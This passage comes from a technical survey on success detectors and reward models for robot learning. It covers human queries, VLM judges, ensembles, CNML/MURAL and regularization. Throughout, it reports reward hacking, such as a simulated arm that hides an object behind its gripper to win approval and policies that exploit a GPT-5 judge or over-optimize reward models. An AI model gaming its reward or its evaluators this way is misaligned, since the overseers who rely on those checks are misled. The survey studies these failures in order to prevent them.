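The confirmed images also help with discriminator overfitting, because they come from the robot's own practice. In the earlier example of 80 morning success images and afternoon practice, an ideal discriminator would score every afternoon image at 0. If the person then confirms 15 afternoon successes, these make up 16% of the success examples. If half of the robot's stored states are afternoon successes, their ideal score rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.5), or about 0.24, while known failures stay at 0, so the policy is again rewarded more for succeeding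 than for failing.

This offsets the mislabelling of successes but doesn't remove it. The algorithm leaves a confirmed image in the buffer, so the image counts as both a success and a failure, while unconfirmed successes count only as failures. EvoHIL has the same weakness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it lowers scores, possibly more in some states than in others.

Discarding the "no" answers also wastes some information. Each one confirms a false positive, which is a good candidate for the store of known exploits that an engineer can include in every training batch.

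### Results in simulation

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated seven-jointed arm that saw only 48×48-pixel images. It had to push a mug to within 3 cm of a goal, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or lift a tennis ball 20 cm above a table. Each task had ten success images, and the algorithm asked a question every 25,000 steps for pushing, every 10,000 for the door and every 1,000 for the ball. Every method had five runs per task:

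| Method | Pushing a mug | Opening a door | Lifting a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | Some runs succeeded | Almost every run failed | Most runs failed |
| True reward for success only | Some runs succeeded | Almost every run failed | Most runs failed |
| RAQ | Some runs succeeded | Some runs succeeded | Slightly worse than VICE |
| Off-policy VICE | All runs succeeded | Some runs succeeded | Well below VICE-RAQ |
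| VICE-RAQ | All runs succeeded | Nearly 100% success in every run | Clearly the best |

The robot in the second row was rewarded only for true success, so it had no false positives to exploit, yet it failed about as often as one with a fixed classifier. As in the ant and pusher experiments, some of the advantage probably comes from a reward that rises as the robot nears the goal, and the results don't separate this from the benefit of fewer false positives.

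### Results on a real arm

On the Sawyer arm, the tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and putting a book into any empty slot on a shelf. Each task started with 80 success images. Training took between an hour and a half and four hours, and the number of questions ranged from 25 to 75:

| Task | Steps | Training time | Questions | Share of states labelled | Time between questions |
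|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 6,200 | 90 minutes | 25 | 0.4% | 3.6 minutes |
| Cloth | 25,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 0.2% | 4.8 minutes |
| Book | 19,000 | 3 hours | 75 | 0.4% | 2.4 minutes |

At five seconds per answer, the 25 questions in the mug task would take about two minutes. Labelling all 6,200 images at the same pace would take more than eight and a half hours. The interruptions are probably a bigger problem than the time spent answering, since somebody has to be available every few minutes. Singh and colleagues regard about 50 questions per run as a real burden and suggest that a better query rule might need fewer.

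They then tested the trained policies ten times on each task:

| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Off-policy VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in all ten, its true rate could be as low as 69%, and if it fails in all ten, its true rate could be as high as 31%. Chance could therefore explain a difference between 100% and 60%, but not one between 100% and 0%.

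The results also depend on luck in training, which more trials would not remove, because each figure appears to describe a single trained policy. In simulation, the same method often succeeded in one run and failed in another. VICE's 0% on the mug task may reflect one bad run, especially since it solved the simulated version five times out of five. The combined results from all three tasks are stronger evidence. VICE-RAQ worked on every task and succeeded in 30 of 30 trials, while RAQ and VICE each had 16 successes.

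The paper doesn't report how many answers were "yes" or how often each classifier accepted a failure, so it is unclear how much of the fixed classifier's failure was exploitation. But the improvement from VICE to VICE-RAQ must have come from the extra success images, because the "no" answers changed nothing.

### Asking before the robot acts

RAQ can ask about a false positive only after the robot has reached it. Reddy and colleagues moved the questions earlier, by asking about behaviour that a model has imagined. Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

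1. Record random behaviour and train a model to predict what each action will do.
2. Use the model to construct an imagined sequence of states that would be useful to ask about.
3. Ask the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on the answers, and repeat until the user is satisfied with its output.
5. Let the agent act on the learned reward.

The search in step 2 looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

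J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how plausible the sequence is under the predictive model, and J(τ) measures how useful it would be to have labels for it. If λ is 0, the sequence may be impossible or incomprehensible. If λ is very large, it will show only ordinary behaviour.

ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. One is the total predicted reward, which, like the RAQ rule, finds behaviour that the reward model may be overrating. The other three find behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, behaviour unlike any labelled so far, and behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. The low-reward sequences provide examples of unsafe behaviour that a competent agent would rarely produce.

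In a two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST's finished reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Reward models trained with earlier methods recognized none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did well on a car-racing video game with image input. A program simulated the user in all these tests, so no person had to interpret a generated image.

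A robot arm would be a harder case. The predictive model would have to realistically predict what happens when a gripper touches a mug, and random movements produce few examples of such contact. If the model can't generate an exploit, the user will never see it. Learned video simulators have improved a great deal since 2019, and WoVR+ already trains robot policies inside one, so the idea may be more practical now.

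### Asking when the robot is stuck

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) involves a person for a different reason. A robot that knocks its object off the table can't continue without help. So that no one has to watch for this throughout training, the paper's method, PAINT, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot can still get back to its starting states. When the prediction falls below 0.5, the robot stops and asks for a reset.

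The robot asks a person at 0.01, when the classifier is confident, and carries on at 0.51, when the classifier is very unsure. Uncertainty therefore isn't what triggers the request, although people sometimes describe it that way. Xie and colleagues mention using the classifier's confidence only as a possible improvement.

The person also labels the states since the last reset, which takes few answers. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so all the recoverable states come before the unrecoverable ones. The person checks the middle state. If that state is recoverable, so are all the earlier ones. If not, all the later ones are unrecoverable too. Each answer halves the number of unlabeled states, so about ten answers label 1,000 states. In a maze task, the person labeled 200,000 states by checking 3,260 of them, or 1.6%. On two object-handling tasks, the robot asked for 80 and 124 resets,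 roughly one for every 25,000 steps. All the experiments were in simulation.

The same binary search could label successes if they last. If a mug stays on the coaster once it gets there, a person could label all 200 images from an attempt by answering about eight questions. If the arm can push the mug off again, the search may land on the wrong moment and mislabel every image after it.

PAINT and RAQ leave opposite errors unchecked. If PAINT's classifier fails to detect that a robot is stuck, the robot doesn't ask for help, and Xie and colleagues warn that this can delay the next reset considerably. Checking the classifier's most favourable judgements, as RAQ does, would be a natural way to catch that mistake.

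### When the person is wrong

All these methods treat the person's answer as correct. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback (2025)* questions this assumption and points out that wrong labels still harm learning even when the algorithm allows for some noise.

The highest-score rule makes the problem worse because it selects the failures that look most like success. Suppose 90% of the queried images show failures, as they might early in training. If the person accepts every real success and mistakes 5% of the failures for successes, then 31% of the "yes" answers are wrong.

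The harm from a wrong answer depends on the method. In RAQ, a mistaken "yes" makes the classifier more confident in a false positive, and a mistaken "no" trains it to reject a real success. In VICE-RAQ, a mistaken "no" only leaves out one additional success example. A mistaken "yes" permanently adds a failure to the success examples, though retraining on visited states limits how much the policy gains from a single bad image. But if the person makes the same mistake every time, each new query adds another failure of the same kind.

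A person who sees only what the detector sees is likely to repeat its mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the best-known case. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. The system selected new pairs for which the model's predictions were least certain. The method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took one evaluator less than an hour. But it also produced a simulated arm that won approval by hiding an object behind its gripper without grasping it.

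Asking the evaluators more questions would not have corrected this, because they would have kept approving. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. *HiL-ResRL (2026)* gives an example from a real robot, where the base camera may not show that a plug is only partly in its socket, but the operator can see it. An engineer could also allow "can't tell" as an answer and leave images that receive it out of the success examples.

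Another approach is to keep people's answers out of the reward. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, ask people which of two states is closer to the goal and use the answers only to decide where the robot should explore. The robot returns to a promising state, moves randomly from there and learns from the recordings how to reach each state it has visited. Wrong answers slow the robot down by sending it to unhelpful places, but they don't change what it counts as reaching a goal. The method worked with answers from more than a hundred untrained people online, and also on real robots. It needs a specific goal state, though, so it doesn't determine whether an unfamiliar image of a mug counts as success.

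### Letting a stronger model answer

In 2025 and 2026, several projects passed some or all of the questions to a vision-language model to reduce costs. *No Free Checker* concludes from about 150 systems that human judgements come closest to the intended task but are too expensive to use everywhere, so researchers mostly use them to train cheaper substitutes.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* comes closest to the RAQ rule. For each attempt, a video model first generates a clip of the robot succeeding from the same starting position. If no image from the real attempt closely resembles the end of that clip, the attempt earns no success reward and GPT-5.5 is not asked about it. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar image, the first image of the attempt, and a picture of success, and answers whether the task is done. The method uses this answer directly as the reward rather than to train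 a classifier.

Choosing the image carefully made the answers much more accurate. On small test sets for closing a tap, GPT-5.5 classified every image correctly when the arm was close to its position in an expert video. When the arm was far from that position, it correctly classified only 20% of successes and 80% of failures. Its overall accuracy fell from 100% to 42% without a picture of success for comparison. In training, asking about the selected image instead of the last one produced better policies with fewer questions.

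The judge was clearly necessary, because otherwise the robot could earn a high reward by copying the expert's arm movements without completing the task. But the judge has to reject such near-successes every time, since the system sends it whichever moment looks most like success. A smaller open model did substantially worse in the same role. *SOLE-R1* found that policies readily exploited GPT-5 when it scored progress throughout each attempt, so even a strong judge isn't safe with every kind of question.

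Other systems divide the work between a model and people. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses LIV to choose the better of two clips, then compares LIV's choice with the prediction of the reward model being trained. The system accepts the choice if the reward model gives it a high probability and reverses it if the probability is very low. People label a random selection of the cases in between, up to 5% of each batch.

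On five simulated tasks, this approach matched PEBBLE, an established method, with half as many human labels (1,000 instead of 2,000). Sending people the doubtful cases worked better than sending them random ones. When LIV supplied all the labels, the robot barely learned, and filtering out the doubtful ones didn't help.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects comparisons that a vision-language model can answer, because these models often return no answer for visually difficult ones. Robots trained this way succeeded in 88.9% of attempts on average, 23.3 percentage points more than with the baseline methods, and learned three tasks on real hardware.

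Both selection rules can miss false positives that the highest-score rule was meant to catch. Ghosh and colleagues consult people when two models disagree, so a false positive that both models accept never reaches a person. Wu and colleagues avoid comparisons that are hard to see, which can exclude attempts in which the gripper hides the object. An engineer who uses either rule could reserve some human reviews for the highest-scoring attempts, including those on which the models agree.

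## Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

An *ensemble* is a group of detectors trained for the same task, whose scores the engineer combines into one reward. The detectors often differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Their scores should be close on images like those in the training data, but may differ on unfamiliar images, where the training data do little to determine the score. The engineer can treat a large difference as a sign that the score is unreliable.

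### Three ways to combine the scores

Let r₁(s), …, r_k(s) be the scores that k detectors give to state s. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

mean: r̄(s) = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(s)

minimum: r_min(s) = minᵢ rᵢ(s)

penalized mean: r_pen(s) = r̄(s) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ ( rᵢ(s) − r̄(s) )²

The sum in the penalized mean is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. The minimum and the penalized mean are *pessimistic rewards*, because they lower the reward where the detectors disagree. With invented scores from five detectors and λ = 2, the rules give:

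| Image | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | 0.95, 0.92, 0.97, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Arm hovering over an empty coaster | 0.99, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gripper hiding an empty coaster | 0.95, 0.90, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The hovering arm fools one of the five detectors, and all the rules for combining their scores give it a low reward. If it fooled four, the mean would be about 0.80, while the minimum would still be 0.05. The hidden coaster fools all five, so none of the rules gives it a low reward.

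The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. A λ of 0.5 worked best in some of Coste and colleagues' experiments with language models. But success probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25, and the same λ would subtract at most 0.125.

Taking the minimum across an ensemble also requires scores on a common scale. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't change how it ranks any pair. The lowest score may therefore come from whichever model has the lowest zero point. Detectors trained on success labels avoid this problem, though one may still be stricter than another.

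A pessimistic rule also rejects some real successes. If each of five detectors independently rejects 5% of successes, requiring all five to accept will reject about 23%.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of five detectors accepts 10% of failures, and the robot earns a reward only when all five accept. If their errors are independent, all five accept a failure with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all make the same errors, they accept 1 failure in 10, the same rate as a single detector.

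Even a small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of an ensemble. If 1% of failures fool all five detectors and their other errors are independent, the ensemble accepts about 1% of failures. That is a thousand times the rate for fully independent errors, and adding more detectors barely changes it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same problem for averaged scores. If each of k detectors has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two detectors' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

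σ² · ( 1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k )

This equals the variance for a smaller number of independent detectors:

k_eff = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · ρ )

With a correlation of ρ = 0.42, five detectors are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that figure above 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

They also bound how far an ensemble overrates the highest-scoring of K candidates, if very large errors are rare. The bound grows with the square root of log K and shrinks with the square root of k_eff, the effective number of independent detectors. Five independent detectors would reduce it to 45% of the bound for a single detector, but five whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.42 would reduce it only to 73%. When the search reacts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if large errors remain equally rare at each new step. A policy that moves into unfamiliar states will probably break that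 condition.

Disagreement between detectors reveals only the part of their error that differs. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal the error detectors share. For example, five scores of 0.93 are equally consistent with a success and with a failure that all five detectors overrate by the same amount. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as simulator state or a person's label.

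### Why detectors share errors

Detectors trained on the same images lack the same examples. If none of the images shows an arm hovering over an empty coaster, no detector has learned to reject it. The detectors' scores for that pose may still differ by chance, but networks of the same design often generalize in similar ways.

Detectors in an ensemble that share a camera can all make the same error without disagreeing. If the gripper completely hides the coaster, the image may be the same whether or not a mug is on it. Any detector that accepts this image when the mug is present must also accept it when the mug is absent, no matter how many networks are trained on the same view.

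Ensemble members can also share errors because they were built on the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. When the researchers used one to choose the best of several outputs, reward models built on the same pretrained network agreed with its choices more than the others did. For summaries of online posts, outputs chosen with a single reward model beat the unoptimized model's output 85.3% of the time. An ensemble built on one pretrained network raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built on five raised it to 90%.

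Small robot classifiers such as those in HIL-SERL put a few trainable layers on top of a standard pretrained image network, so five copies trained with different random seeds would share nearly everything except those layers.

Large models from different companies do not make independent errors either. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images and found that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, shared errors produced a wrong majority even though the best model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models.

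*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading language models from different providers when they judge pairs of answers. The correlation between Gemini models was 0.40, so choosing different providers made little difference. The leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models than with each other. The study did not test robot videos, so these figures are only a guide.

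Before training the policy, an engineer can measure how much the detectors' errors overlap by running every detector on the same set of labelled failures. If each of five detectors accepts 20 of 200 failures and their errors are independent, all five will almost never accept the same failure. If all five do accept the same 12 failures, the ensemble's false positive rate on that set is 6%. Those 12 images also show which errors the detectors share.

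### Results with robots and simulated agents

In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) used two detectors on a real arm. The arm had to insert a peg into a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance, or a flexible clip into its housing, while the socket's position varied by 2 to 4 cm. A network classified images from a camera in the gripper by whether the part was in place, and the robot received a reward when the network's output exceeded 88%.

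Vecerik and colleagues' policy occasionally exploited false positives from its success detector. They suspected that the policy had too much information about the detector, because its inputs included features computed inside the detector network. They therefore trained a second detector, gave the policy features from only one of the two, and rewarded it only when both detectors' outputs exceeded 88%.

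According to the paper, this prevented the exploitation and further reduced false positives. But the paper gives no error counts, and because the researchers made two changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from requiring the detectors to agree and how much from hiding one detector's features. The policy also learned from 20 to 30 successful demonstrations, which probably kept it away from many unusual states.

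The clearest success for an ensemble comes from McKinney and colleagues' two-room simulation, where many policies trained on a single frozen reward network had failed. The researchers trained five networks, each on a different random resample of the data, then put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. Across 20 runs, every new policy trained on this average did at least as well as the policy that had gathered the data.

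The mean worked there because the false high scores were accidental and differed between networks. A state in the outer room might score very high on one network and low on the other four, so its average was unremarkable. The setting also favoured an ensemble because each network received only a code for the robot's current location, with nothing to indicate that two locations were alike. Image networks can far more easily make the same mistake about similar-looking scenes. McKinney and colleagues warn that a remedy that works in such small experiments may fail at a larger scale.

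Xu and Denil used the minimum of several reward models' predictions as the reward. The models had different starting weights but learned from images of the same attempts. On the walking task, the ensemble initially trained a better policy than a single model did, but performance soon deteriorated. Xu and Denil explain that by then none of the models could make reliable predictions. All of them judged still images, so they may well have overrated the same motionless walking pose. The ensemble didn't help on the lifting task.

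### Language models in 2023

Coste and colleagues ran the most systematic early comparison of the three rules, using reward models for written answers. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement and trained five small models on its preferences, with the same data but different random seeds. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

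In the first experiment, the ensemble was used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. As the number of answers grew, true quality did not fall under the minimum or the penalized mean, but it did fall under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalized mean reduced it, but stopped it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

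Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. Their ensembles usually beat single reward models, but every member shared some biases. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data contained lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training on an ensemble. Three of the five members produced a similar rise when used alone. Summaries also doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the outputs far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

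### Tests since 2025

Recent tests on robots are scarce. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a robot policy on an ensemble of general vision-language detectors and counted the false positives the policy exploited.

ROBOMETER and RoboReward came from different research groups, but in the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues, both scored attempts on the wrong drawer about as high as successful ones. This suggests that an ensemble of the two would give little protection against this failure.

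Luo and colleagues tested a combination with a more useful second member, a small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task. They multiplied its output by ROBOMETER's success probability. Like the minimum, the product is high only when both scores are high. Three-quarters of the labelled attempts came from policies in earlier development runs, so the data included failures that training had produced. The classifier also used the policy's two cameras, while ROBOMETER used a separate one.

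They trained five policies on each reward, starting from the same policy with a 23% success rate, and compared 2,560 attempts before and after training:

| | ROBOMETER | ROBOMETER × classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 31.4% | 38.5% |
| Other failures that became successes | 302 | 422 |
| Other failures that became wrong-drawer failures | 189 | 133 |
| Successes that became wrong-drawer failures | 45 | 19 |
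| Wrong-drawer failures that became successes | 50 | 83 |

The combination clearly helped, though most of the improvement probably came from the labelled data. On a larger set of recorded attempts, the small classifier alone ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure in 86% of pairs, compared with 83% for the product and 37% for ROBOMETER. An engineer with such a classifier might do as well without ROBOMETER. Even with the product, no single training run provided enough evidence to rule out a small increase in wrong-drawer failures.

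Asking one model several questions can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute. Chen and colleagues combined TOPReward's scores from several prompts to reach their AUROC of 0.965, which they measured only on recorded attempts. Luo and colleagues subtracted ROBOMETER's score for an instruction naming the wrong drawer from its score for the correct instruction, but the difference still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

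*CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for software agents that operate computers, proposes handling disagreement differently, by giving a verdict of success or failure only when all the judgements agree. A robot system could leave attempts without a verdict out of training instead of scoring them as failures. This would avoid punishing doubtful successes, but it would require more attempts and would not correct errors on which all the judgements agree.

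Ensembles may be more useful against wrong training labels. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), simulated robots learned from an ensemble of rewards fitted to preferences between attempts. Their performance fell little when up to 30% of the preferences were false, while a baseline method's dropped significantly. But the experiment did not test whether policies found new errors in the finished rewards.

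### Fitting both labels to the same state

*Conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (CNML) estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It measures how easily a classifier could fit either label to a given state s:

1. Start with a dataset of success examples labelled 1 and visited states labelled 0.
2. Add s with the label "success", fit the classifier, and record the probability p₁ that it gives to success at s.
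3. Replace that label with "failure", fit the classifier again, and record the probability p₀ that it gives to failure at s.
4. Divide so that the two results add up to 1:

r(s) = p₁ / ( p₁ + p₀ )

If s is unlike anything in the dataset, the classifier can fit either label easily, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and r(s) is close to 0.5. If s closely resembles many known failures, the classifier can't fit a success label without misclassifying those failures, so p₁ is low and r(s) is close to 0.

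The calculation is exact when the classifier stores a separate probability for each state and doesn't generalize between them. Suppose the dataset contains s as a failure n times and as a success g times. Adding one more success makes the best-fitting success probability

p₁ = (g + 1) / (n + g + 1)

Adding one more failure instead makes the best-fitting failure probability

p₀ = (n + 1) / (n + g + 1)

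The denominators cancel in the final division, which leaves

r(s) = (g + 1) / (n + g + 2)

A state that never appears among the success examples has g = 0, so its score is 1/(n + 2). An ordinary classifier fitted to the same counts would give g/(n + g):

| Times seen as a failure | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
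| 98 | 0 | 0.01 |

A state that appears eight times among the success examples scores 0.9 before the robot's first visit. After eight visits, it scores 0.5, the same value an ideal VICE discriminator reaches.

### MURAL

In MURAL, which trains on the same kinds of examples as VICE, Li and colleagues used CNML to help robots that had not yet succeeded. For such robots, an ordinary classifier may score every state near 0. CNML gives familiar states low scores and new ones scores of up to about 0.5, which rewards the policy for exploring. The network also generalizes, so unfamiliar states that resemble the success examples tend to score higher than those that resemble known failures.

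The exact method is far too slow because it fits the classifier twice for every state it scores, which took 15 to 21 seconds per state on the hardware Li and colleagues used. They therefore trained a network whose starting weights were easy to adapt, so that one small update for each label gave an approximate answer in about 0.009 seconds. With this approximation, a training round of 1,000 robot steps took 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier and more than four hours for the exact method.

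MURAL was tested on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a Sawyer arm (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), a maze for a four-legged robot, and moving an object with a robotic hand. Each task had 150 success examples, and each method had five runs. MURAL learned faster than VICE and often finished with a higher success rate. It generally matched or beat a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

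Li and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effects of exploration and guidance. When they shuffled a maze's coordinates so that neighbouring places no longer looked alike, MURAL still solved it in most runs, while VICE did not. MURAL did better in the original maze, where it could generalize between neighbouring places. There, the robot had visited only about 70% of the maze by the end of training, so it was not simply searching everywhere. A version that used CNML only as a novelty bonus, without the success examples, performed poorly.

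These results show that the method helps robots find a goal, but they provide little evidence about false positives because the paper measures success and distance to the goal, not how often the classifier accepted failures. The classifiers also received coordinates rather than camera images, and all the tests were in simulation.

The fast approximation can also be wrong about what is new. *Outcome-Directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) used it to choose practice goals for simulated robots. Numerical errors sometimes made places near the start, or at the edge of the explored area, look uncertain, so the method also favoured goals that took longer to reach.

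### Rewarding uncertainty or punishing it

MURAL and a pessimistic ensemble treat the same unfamiliar state in opposite ways. If the arm folds into a pose that is missing from the training images, MURAL gives the pose a score near 0.5, which rewards the policy for reaching it. If an ensemble's detectors disagree about the pose, the minimum or the penalized mean of their scores is low, so the policy gets little reward for returning to it.

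The optimistic score is safe only because each visit lowers it. In the tabular case, the policy earns a reward of 0.5 on its first visit to a false positive state, 0.33 on the second and 0.25 on the third. The total over the first 100 visits is about 4.2, whereas a frozen detector that scored the state at 1 would give 100. If the engineer stops retraining the classifier, the score stops falling, and the policy can keep collecting reward from states that are merely unfamiliar.

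Visits also lower the score of unrecognized successes. If no success example shows the mug with its handle turned away, and the network doesn't generalize from the other examples, the score for that arrangement falls to 0.1 after eight visits, just as it would for a failure. MURAL still needs varied success examples and a person to confirm new ones.

An optimistic reward suits a robot that has not found the goal, can visit strange states without damage, and uses a classifier that keeps learning from those visits. It doesn't work well with a success threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, a new state that scores 0.5 gets no reward, and if the threshold is below 0.5, every new state would count as a success.

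Pessimism is the better choice when the detector stays fixed, when a detected success ends the attempt, or when an unfamiliar movement could break something. It works best if the policy already succeeds sometimes, because familiar successes then provide enough reward to learn from. A robot that starts with random movements may receive almost no reward because the detector is uncertain about every promising state.

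*RARM* (2026) applies pessimism to a progress score. It compares the robot's behaviour with a single successful demonstration and rewards only forward progress that it can locate confidently. In simulation and on real robots, this worked better than rewards from vision-language models or from raw similarity to the demonstration, and further tests confirmed that the confidence requirement mattered. The method needs a demonstration that is representative of the task, so a robot that finds a different but valid solution may receive little reward. Xu and Denil's gate, which cancels rewards in unfamiliar states, is pessimistic in the same way.

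An engineer could also keep exploration and success separate. A novelty bonus that shrinks after each visit to a state would encourage exploration, and only a score that is pessimistic about unfamiliar states would decide when the task is done. In Li and colleagues' experiments, VICE with a novelty bonus did worse than MURAL, but VICE's score was not pessimistic in this way, so they did not test the full combination.

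## Regularizing the classifier and limiting policy change

*Regularization* means training a network so that it fits its examples less exactly. It takes far less compute than an ensemble, and it can keep a success detector's score from jumping between nearly identical images and make the detector rely less on irrelevant details such as lighting. An engineer can also leave the detector unchanged and limit how much training changes the policy.

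### Mixup

Singh and colleagues regularized their image classifiers with *mixup*, which trains on blends of two images instead of the images themselves. Let sᵢ and sⱼ be two training images with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. For a random number λ between 0 and 1, the blended image and its label are

s̃ = λ · sᵢ + (1 − λ) · sⱼ

ỹ = λ · yᵢ + (1 − λ) · yⱼ

The random number λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely, and larger values of α give more even blends.

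Suppose the first image shows the mug on the coaster, the second shows it 10 cm to the left, and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 100 in the second becomes 170. The blended image shows a clear mug on the coaster and a faint one beside it, and its label is 0.7. The cross-entropy loss on this image is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier outputs 0.7, and rises to 1.39 when it outputs 0.99. Training therefore discourages abrupt changes in the classifier's output from failure to success.

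Mixup mainly keeps the reward informative. Singh and colleagues note that an ordinary network's output can change drastically after a small change in the image. A policy trained on such a classifier learns little until it crosses the decision boundary. If the score rises gradually, the policy is rewarded for partial progress, though thresholding the reward removes most of that benefit. The score may also still jump as a real mug slides across the table, because a mug halfway to the coaster doesn't look like the overlaid images that mixup produces by blending training examples.

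Singh and colleagues compared mixup at α = 1 with no mixup on their three simulated tasks. Mixup greatly helped with opening the door and lifting the ball but slightly hurt performance on pushing the mug. Pushing was the task that off-policy VICE solved in every run, so its reward may have needed little smoothing. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't report whether mixup changed the number of false positives.

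### Image augmentation and dropout

*Augmentation* alters training images in ways that shouldn't affect the label. Xu and Denil randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and flipped the images, and added noise. They also used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend on any one of them.

In Xu and Denil's simulated tasks, regularizing the discriminator with augmentation and dropout made little difference on walking. On lifting, the unregularized discriminator overfitted from the start and the policy didn't learn, whereas the policy trained with the regularized discriminator did. Xu and Denil added augmentation and dropout together, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

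Xu and Denil applied these measures to the standard discriminator that they compared with positive-unlabelled learning. The measures delayed overfitting but did not prevent it, and the discriminator still increasingly rejected held-out demonstrations.

For a discriminator, augmentation mainly keeps the reward informative. For a fixed classifier, it could also remove some false positives, such as an empty coaster that the classifier accepts because the lighting resembles that in the success images. But each alteration has to preserve the label. Flipping an image does so in the mug task, but not when the instruction is to open the left-hand drawer. Cropping out the coaster's edge can hide the overhang that makes an attempt a failure.

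### Weight decay and early stopping

*Weight decay* keeps the numbers inside a network small. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + (c/2) · ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Luo and colleagues used c = 0.01 for the small drawer classifier whose output they multiplied by ROBOMETER's score. They had only 384 labelled attempts for 256 inputs, so an unpenalized classifier could easily fit chance patterns in the data. They don't report results without the penalty.

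Stopping the classifier's training early has a similar effect, because the weights have less time to grow. Both methods mainly stabilize training. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that a penalty on squared weights appeared to stabilize its real-world experiment, but notes that it did not rigorously test such implementation details.

These methods can also mislead the policy. Li and colleagues illustrate this in their MURAL paper with a maze in which the robot starts at the top left and the success examples lie at the bottom right. Weight decay or early stopping can keep the classifier from scoring every visited place near 0, but the scores can then rise toward a peak in the wrong place. This is probably because the classifier generalizes by position and ignores the walls, so a dead end next to the goal can score higher than the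 corridor that leads to the goal.

The illustration does not measure how regularizers compare, but in the paper's experiments, VICE's standard classifier did reward closeness to the goal, and the robot got stuck. A local peak in the classifier's score can trap a policy even if the score there stays below a success threshold. With log p as the reward, a dead end scored 0.4 earns −0.9 per step, while a corridor scored 0.1 earns −2.3. If the corridor is the correct route, the robot gets less reward for each step along it than for each step it stays in the dead end.

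### Gradient penalties and limits on capacity

Other methods limit the steepness of the score directly. Let f(s) be the classifier's log-odds of success. The score is *Lipschitz* with constant K if, for any two images,

|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ K · ‖s − s′‖

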